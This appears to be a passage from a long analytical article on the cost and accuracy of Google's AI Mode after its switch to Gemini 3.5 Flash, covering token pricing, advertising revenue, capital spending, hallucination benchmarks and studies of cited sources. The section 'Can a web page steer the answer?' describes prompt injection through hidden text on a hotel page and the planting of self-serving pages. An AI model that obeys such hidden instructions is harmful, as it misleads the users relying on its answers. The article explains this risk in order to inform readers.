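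The thinking level changes the number of output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Removing all 1,000 thinking tokens from the example saves 0.9 cents, while raising them to 5,000 doubles the total cost to 7.2 cents. Artificial Analysis measured the effect on a later model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cost $0.58 per index task at high, $0.41 at medium and $0.24 at low. Medium cost 29% less than high and scored two index points lower, a trade that would clearly be worth making for most search questions.

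| Change to the example | Average per question | A billion questions a day, for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6¢ | $13.1 billion |
| No thinking tokens | 2.7¢ | $9.9 billion |
| 60% of questions to Flash-Lite, 5% to 3.1 Pro | 2.0¢ | $7.3 billion |
| Both, with thinking kept only on 3.1 Pro | 1.5¢ | $5.6 billion |
| Every question a simple one, all on 3.5 Flash | 0.3¢ | $1.1 billion |

The last row uses the simple question from the energy estimate, with 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. The mix of questions may affect cost more than any of the engineering does. If most AI Mode questions are this simple, such as when a museum opens, the $13 billion figure is far too high even at list prices.

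### Is a free global default plausible?

The number of chips gives a rough estimate of Google's own cost. Suppose each busy chip costs Google $3 an hour, including electricity, the building and a share of the spare capacity for peak hours. This rate is a guess, and the results scale in proportion to it. The earlier central estimate of 30,000 chips then gives 0.2 cents per question, or $0.8 billion a year. With 100,000 chips, it is 0.7 cents per question, or $2.6 billion a year. Electricity is a small part of this, because at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 0.9 watt-hours estimated for an answer cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

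Newer chips should lower the cost further. Pichai told investors in April that the TPU 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, which would cut the chip cost of an answer by about 44%.

Google's Search revenue was running at roughly $250 billion a year in 2026, or about 5 cents for each of the five trillion searches a year that Google reports. The true average is probably a little lower, because Google said "over" five trillion and the revenue includes ads in products such as Gmail and Maps. A billion AI Mode questions a day would take up about 5% of Search revenue at list prices and 1% or less at the estimated cost, which Google can afford.

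However, the list price matters when chips are scarce. Pichai said in April that Cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. Google can't use a chip to serve a paying customer while using it to answer free questions, so the revenue it gives up may be closer to the list price, minus any discounts for large customers. By that measure, the free default could cost Google several billion dollars a year, even if its electricity and hardware bills are small.

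### Does advertising cover it?

Google was still developing ads for AI Mode when it made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model. In April, its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, described a pilot called Direct Offers, which Gap, L'Oréal and Chewy had joined. He also described a format Google was testing that shows retailers selling the products AI Mode recommends. Shoppers could also buy from Ulta Beauty without leaving AI Mode.

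On the same call, an analyst said that historically only about 20% of searches have shown ads, and Schindler said he saw room for that share to grow. If the average search earns 5 cents and a fifth of searches show ads, each search with ads earns about 25 cents. By comparison, if AI Mode showed ads on a fifth of its answers, each of those would need to earn 3.5 cents to cover a cost of 0.7 cents per answer.

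Schindler also said Gemini's understanding of what people want helps Google place ads on long, complex searches that were previously hard to make money from. AI Mode's longer questions cost very little more to process, since ten extra tokens add 0.0015 cents at list price. An advertiser may learn from those extra words that a family has a toddler and no car.

Search revenue kept growing in 2026, but more slowly each quarter:

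| Quarter of 2026 | Growth in Search revenue from a year earlier |
| --- | --- |
| First | 19% |
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 12% |

The third-quarter total was $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that lower earnings from AI Mode were one reason Search growth slowed. According to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026), Schindler also cited currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, but didn't disclose how much less an AI Mode question earns.

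Alphabet's quarterly filing shows that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price per click rose 4%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Together these give growth of about 12%, which matches the revenue figure. Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but gave no percentage. If it was above 8%, people were clicking on fewer ads per search. This would fit a shift towards AI Mode, though the click figures also include Gmail, Maps and Google Play.

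Schindler's defense was that most AI Mode questions are "incremental", meaning that people wouldn't otherwise have asked them on Google. He added that many come early in a purchase, when people are still deciding what they want. Suppose an ordinary search earns 5 cents, and an AI Mode question earns 2 cents and costs 0.5 cents. An incremental question then adds 1.5 cents, while one that replaces an ordinary search loses 3.5 cents, ignoring the small cost of the ordinary search. In this example, Google makes more money with AI Mode only if more than 70% of the questions are incremental, and Schindler's "most" could mean 55% or 95%.

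The model's price was probably a secondary concern for Google. In the same example, halving the model's cost would save a quarter of a cent per question, while closing the advertising gap would bring in 3 cents.

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since the company went public in 2004, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). Earnings per share had also missed expectations, and Alphabet's capital spending had more than doubled from a year earlier, so AI Mode doesn't account for the whole fall. Google still extended AI Mode ads to 10 more countries that week.

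### How much do subscribers contribute?

Everyone gets the default model for free, and subscribers pay for extra models, higher limits and early features. After I/O, Google offered a new $100 Ultra plan and cut the top Ultra plan from $250 to $200 a month, according to Digital Applied (2026).

At list prices, a Pro subscriber's $19.99 a month would buy about 555 answers to the three-towns question, or 18 a day. Few people ask that many questions, so subscribers probably cover their own AI Mode use, though the fee also has to cover the Gemini app and other benefits. To fund the whole $13.1 billion, Google would need about 55 million Pro subscribers who used only AI Mode.

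Alphabet had 350 million paid subscriptions in April, up from the 325 million reported in Google's *Q4 earnings call*. Most are for YouTube and Google One, which sells storage and AI plans, and Alphabet doesn't report how many subscribers pay for AI. Subscriptions may become important for agents that run continuously, but advertising matters much more for the default model.

### What does Alphabet's capital spending have to do with it?

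Alphabet has to buy the chips and build the data centers before it can earn anything from them. In the first quarter, about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. This spending reduces profit gradually through depreciation, which chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi warned would keep rising.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
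| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending | $35.7 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.1 billion | -$9.1 billion |
| Forecast of capital spending for the full year | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion |

Alphabet had forecast $175 to $185 billion at the start of the year, and it expects another significant increase in 2027. Its filing also lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights.

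AI Mode can account for only a small part of this investment. Running the example for a full year at list prices would cost about one-fourth of what Alphabet invested in the third quarter. Google also needs the chips for training and for Cloud, where revenue more than doubled to $30.71 billion. Alphabet divides infrastructure costs between Cloud and Google's consumer services according to use, but it doesn't publish AI Mode's share.

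Advertisers provide most of Alphabet's current income, while shareholders carry the risk that the investment won't pay off. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter, to $40.58 billion, so it had enough profit to pay for AI Mode, but it was spending cash faster than the business generated it.

### How long was 3.5 Flash economic as the default?

For developers, 3.5 Flash was good value for only two or three months. The table gives each model's list price at launch and the cost of the example, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens.

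| Model | Launch | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May | $1.50 / $9.00 | 3.6¢ |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | $1.50 / $7.50 | 3.4¢ |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | $0.75 / $3.75 | 1.7¢ |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | $0.75 / $3.75 | 1.7¢ |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | $1.50 / $7.50 | 3.4¢ |

In July, 3.6 Flash matched 3.5 Flash on the Intelligence Index and cost $0.50 per task instead of $0.59, according to Artificial Analysis. Google launched 3.7 Flash on 13 August (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*). The new model was better and cost less than half as much per token. Google later extended the same discount to 3.6 Flash but not to 3.5 Flash, which still cost $1.50 and $9 at the end of November. By then, developers had little reason to choose 3.5 Flash for a new project.

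However, the low prices are partly a promotion. Google plans to double the prices of 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. In September, 3.7 Flash cost $0.40 per index task. At the standard price it would have cost $0.80, more than 3.5 Flash cost in July. The index changed between July and September, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that newer Flash models were much cheaper for Google to run on long tasks.

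A discount for developers doesn't save Search any money, which may help explain why Google kept 3.5 Flash as the default for 114 days after releasing 3.6 Flash. Changing the default means testing the new model on real searches and moving a huge amount of traffic, which may not have been worthwhile for a modest saving. Google could also use the newer models to attract subscribers in the meantime.

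Cost probably wasn't the main reason for the change in November either. At list prices, the example costs only 6% less to answer with Hydrogen than with 3.5 Flash. The five-question conversation costs 18 cents with Hydrogen, 11% less than with 3.5 Flash, because Google charges half as much for cached input. However, Google will start charging developers for writing to the cache on 12 January 2027. Google more likely wanted better answers for about the same money, since it could have chosen Flash-Lite if it had only wanted the lowest list price per answer.

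## Did the new model make AI Mode's answers more accurate?

The new model probably made AI Mode's answers somewhat more accurate, but there doesn't appear to be any published comparison of answers from before and after the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a test without search, 3.5 Flash gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Flash, mainly because it declined more of the questions it couldn't answer. In an outside test that began on the day of the switch, AI Mode was right about established facts 90% to 100% of the time and fully accurate about very recent news roughly 75% of the time.

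"Accurate" can mean several things here. Suppose the parent from the earlier example asks whether the pool in Town B opens on Mondays:

- The model may or may not know the answer from its training.
- If it doesn't know, it can admit that or guess.
- If AI Mode retrieves the pool's website, the answer may or may not match what the page says.

A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. If it recalls the right hours from its training data but links to a page about a different pool, the answer is correct but the parent can't use the link to check it. If the pool's website is out of date, the answer can match it exactly and the family may still find the pool closed.

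### What does a 61% hallucination rate mean?

On launch day, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 61% for 3.5 Flash at the high thinking level, 31 points lower than for Gemini 3 Flash. The figure comes from AA-Omniscience, the company's test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The questions are meant for experts, and one asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

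The model gets no search or other tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis calculates two main results:

score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The second formula measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, counting only the questions it failed to get right.

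*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports scores of 23 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26 for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* lists the rivals' hallucination rates. Solving the two formulas together gives the approximate results per 100 questions. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score |
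| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 42 | 4 | 92% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52 | 29 | 19 | 61% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |

3.5 Flash answered about 29% of these very difficult questions wrongly. It failed to get 48 of the 100 right, and the 61% figure is the approximate share of those 48 that it answered wrongly.

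The same rate would be much less worrying on easier questions. If a model answered 95 of 100 questions about museum hours correctly and three of the other five incorrectly, its hallucination rate would be 60%, but only three of the 100 questions would get wrong answers.

In the table, 3.5 Flash gave about 13 fewer wrong answers per 100 than Gemini 3 Flash because it guessed less. It doesn't seem to have known more, since it got slightly fewer questions right. Guessing had been a clear weakness of the older model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) reported that when Google released the model in December 2025, it had the highest accuracy of any model tested but a hallucination rate of 91%.

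### How do models from late 2026 compare?

Google's newer models guess much less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest on the leaderboard. Carbon's score of 54 implies it got about 59 of every 100 questions right and about 5 wrong.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate therefore works out to roughly 70%, higher than 3.5 Flash's, although it gave fewer wrong answers overall.

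These comparisons are approximate because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy for the best models. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the improvement from 3.5 Flash to Carbon is probably real.

### Why a test without search doesn't measure AI Mode

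AI Mode normally gives the model retrieved pages, so a question that 3.5 Flash fails from memory may be easy once it has the right page. People also often use search to find recent facts, but fewer than 2% of AA-Omniscience's questions depend on facts that first became available in 2025.

The test is still somewhat relevant. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs background knowledge to search well, since it may have to recognize an acronym before it can look it up. And when the retrieved pages don't contain the answer, a model that tends to guess may answer from memory. The fall from 92% to 61% should help in these cases, although there is no direct evidence that a model that declines to answer more often without search also does so when it has web pages to read.

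Search usually makes models more accurate. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, in Google's own tests, models did substantially better on tasks with search than on questions they had to answer from memory. Those tests didn't cover AI Mode. Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* cites reporting that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in an internal Google test, and that Google says AI Overviews do better than the model by itself. Google's claim is plausible, but the 28% can't serve as a baseline for AI Mode without results for the model and AI Mode on the same questions.

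### What can go wrong with grounding?

The retrieved pages may be poor sources. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an Overview that gave 1987 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum instead of 1986. The Overview cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. A more capable model might detect the conflict, but it can't always determine which page is right.

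The model can also misread a good page after the ranking systems find it. Asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. In another case, it found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which included Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

Questions that need several searches carry an additional risk, because one wrong result can go unnoticed among the correct ones. Suppose each of the family's ten searches has a 95% chance of returning correct information, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per search, it would be about 90%. Many of these errors wouldn't matter, such as a wrong forecast for the region. But a mistake about whether Town B's pool is closed for repairs could make the recommendation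 wrong, even if the other nine searches were correct. Tests that ask for a single fact don't measure this risk.

### Can a web page steer the answer?

A website owner can try to influence an answer by publishing a false or self-serving page. One BBC podcast host got Google to cite a self-published post this way, according to Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026). This happened in an AI Overview before the May switch, and one success doesn't show how often such attempts work. Obscure subjects are probably the easiest targets, because few other pages contradict the planted one. Fan-out might make this worse, since it can turn a broad question into narrow searches with few good results.

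Prompt injection is a more technical attack, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input. A hotel's page could contain invisible text such as "recommend this hotel above all others", and a vulnerable model might follow it. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) reports Google's claim that Gemini 3 had "increased resistance to prompt injections". But a model that ignores every hidden instruction can still repeat false claims that a page makes openly about the hotel's rooms. There don't seem to be public figures on how often either method works against AI Mode.

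### Which studies tested the live products?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 are the most useful here. The only one that covers AI Mode is Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children. The other three examine AI Overviews:

- Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a study that the AI company Oumi did for The New York Times.
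- Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected Overviews for popular searches.
- Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested health questions.

| Study | Dates | Sample | Main error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Webb | October 2025 and February 2026 | 4,326 factual questions | 9% of answers wrong in the second round |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 7,583 Overviews from 55,393 searches | 11% of claims unsupported |
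| Common Sense Media | 19 May to 1 July 2026 | Over 2,600 prompts on AI Mode and AI Overviews | About 25% of AI Mode's answers on recent news not fully accurate |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 16 to 18 September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | About 43% of cited statements unsupported |

The last two studies fall between 19 May and 12 November 2026, when 3.5 Flash was AI Mode's default. Common Sense Media doesn't name the model that generated the answers, but 3.5 Flash probably generated most of those in AI Mode. Agnoli and colleagues tested only AI Overviews. Google had not announced a switch to 3.5 Flash for that feature, so their results may come from a different model.

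None of the four compares AI Mode before and after the switch. The spring and September results for AI Overviews cannot replace that comparison, because their questions and checking methods differed too much.

### How accurate was AI Mode in the summer of 2026?

Common Sense Media's figure of 90% to 100% for AI Mode is for questions with known answers, such as who holds an office or a sports record. AI Overviews got 85% to 90% of these right. For news from the previous few days, both features were fully accurate about 75% of the time. In the other answers, they usually described the general situation correctly but got details wrong. During a disease outbreak, for example, both identified the disease but gave case numbers that didn't match the official ones.

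The testers also asked about events that hadn't happened, such as the result of "yesterday's" Senate vote when there had been no vote the day before. AI Mode rejected the false premise about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for AI Overviews. But both features made some serious mistakes. When asked for the final outcome of a government case against TikTok, both said the case had concluded while it was still being litigated. Both also sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023.

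3.5 Flash may well have contributed to AI Mode's lead over AI Overviews, but the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because AI Mode also keeps the context of a conversation and uses its own fan-out.

The percentages are also fairly rough. The test of recent events had 280 prompts, split between two features and several kinds of question, so some of the results for AI Mode probably come from only a few dozen prompts. The researchers used test accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old in the San Francisco Bay Area, so adults might get different answers.

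The answers weren't very consistent either. Across the two features combined, 43% of repeated, identical history queries returned answers that differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. Testing each question only once can therefore miss errors that another user would see.

### Do the cited pages support the answers?

AI Overviews often make claims that their cited pages don't support, but estimates vary widely. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model check each one against the cited pages. The pages didn't address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. The average Overview had about 13 claims, so it contained between one and two that its sources didn't support.

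In its February round, Oumi found that the sources supported only 67% of claims. Of the 1,609 Overviews it could assess, 91% had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. An Overview with even one unsupported side remark did not count as fully supported.

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements in health Overviews were supported, with a confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's answer included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

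These differences don't show that citations got worse between April and September. More than half of the searches in Xu and colleagues' study were about sports, where a page often states the score outright. The health questions were much longer and more complicated. The automatic checkers also differed. Agnoli and colleagues' checker was stricter than human reviewers, so they corrected its raw result of 47.1% upwards.

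Agnoli and colleagues compared the Overviews with grading criteria written by physicians and found no correlation between how well the cited pages supported an answer and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without any citations did about as well as the others. This may be because the model writes largely from what it learned in training and the system adds links afterwards, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was happening.

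The same study found that Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, with most of the lost points due to missing information rather than false claims. More worryingly, where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim.

### What happened the last time Google changed models?

Oumi's study comes closest to the missing comparison. Oumi ran the same questions through AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder.

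For 158 of the questions, Oumi could reliably compare both the answers and their sources:

| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Right and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The answers became more accurate but harder to check. The gain in accuracy comes from only about eight questions, so it could partly be chance, but the drop in answers fully supported by their links is larger. The move to 3.5 Flash may not have had the same effect in AI Mode. Given these results, though, even if Google had published a lower error rate, it wouldn't show that users could rely on the links.

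### What does Google say about the studies?

Google said Oumi's study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA, the set of questions Oumi used, doesn't represent what people search for and contains some wrong answers. OpenAI created SimpleQA to be difficult. Google prefers its own checked version, which has about a quarter of the questions.

Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions of SimpleQA are within about 3% of each other, so the errors in SimpleQA probably don't change the result much. This doesn't answer the objection about real searches, and Google is probably right that people ask easier questions on average. Webb also acknowledged that Oumi couldn't know exactly what text Google gave the model. Some claims that Oumi marked as unsupported may have come from a part of the page that Oumi didn't check.

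*Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google dismissed Common Sense Media's tests as "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries". The questions about imaginary Senate votes are contrived, but asking who holds an office is ordinary. Common Sense Media showed Google a draft and made factual corrections before publication. It wrote that its findings didn't depend on individual prompts, many of which it had run several times.

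Both objections would be more convincing if Google published results for a representative sample of real searches, which only Google has. It doesn't appear to have released figures on how often AI Mode's answers are accurate or supported by their citations, for either 3.5 Flash or the previous default. Its public claims are more general. Xu and colleagues quote Google as saying that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Pichai was more cautious in a November 2025 BBC interview, warning people not to "blindly trust" AI tools because they are "prone to errors".

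A direct test would mean asking AI Mode the same few thousand questions with each default model, keeping the search index and other settings fixed, and having people check the answers and links. Google could still do this internally. Outsiders would need answers they had saved before 19 May, and since 12 November they can no longer collect new ones from 3.5 Flash as the default.
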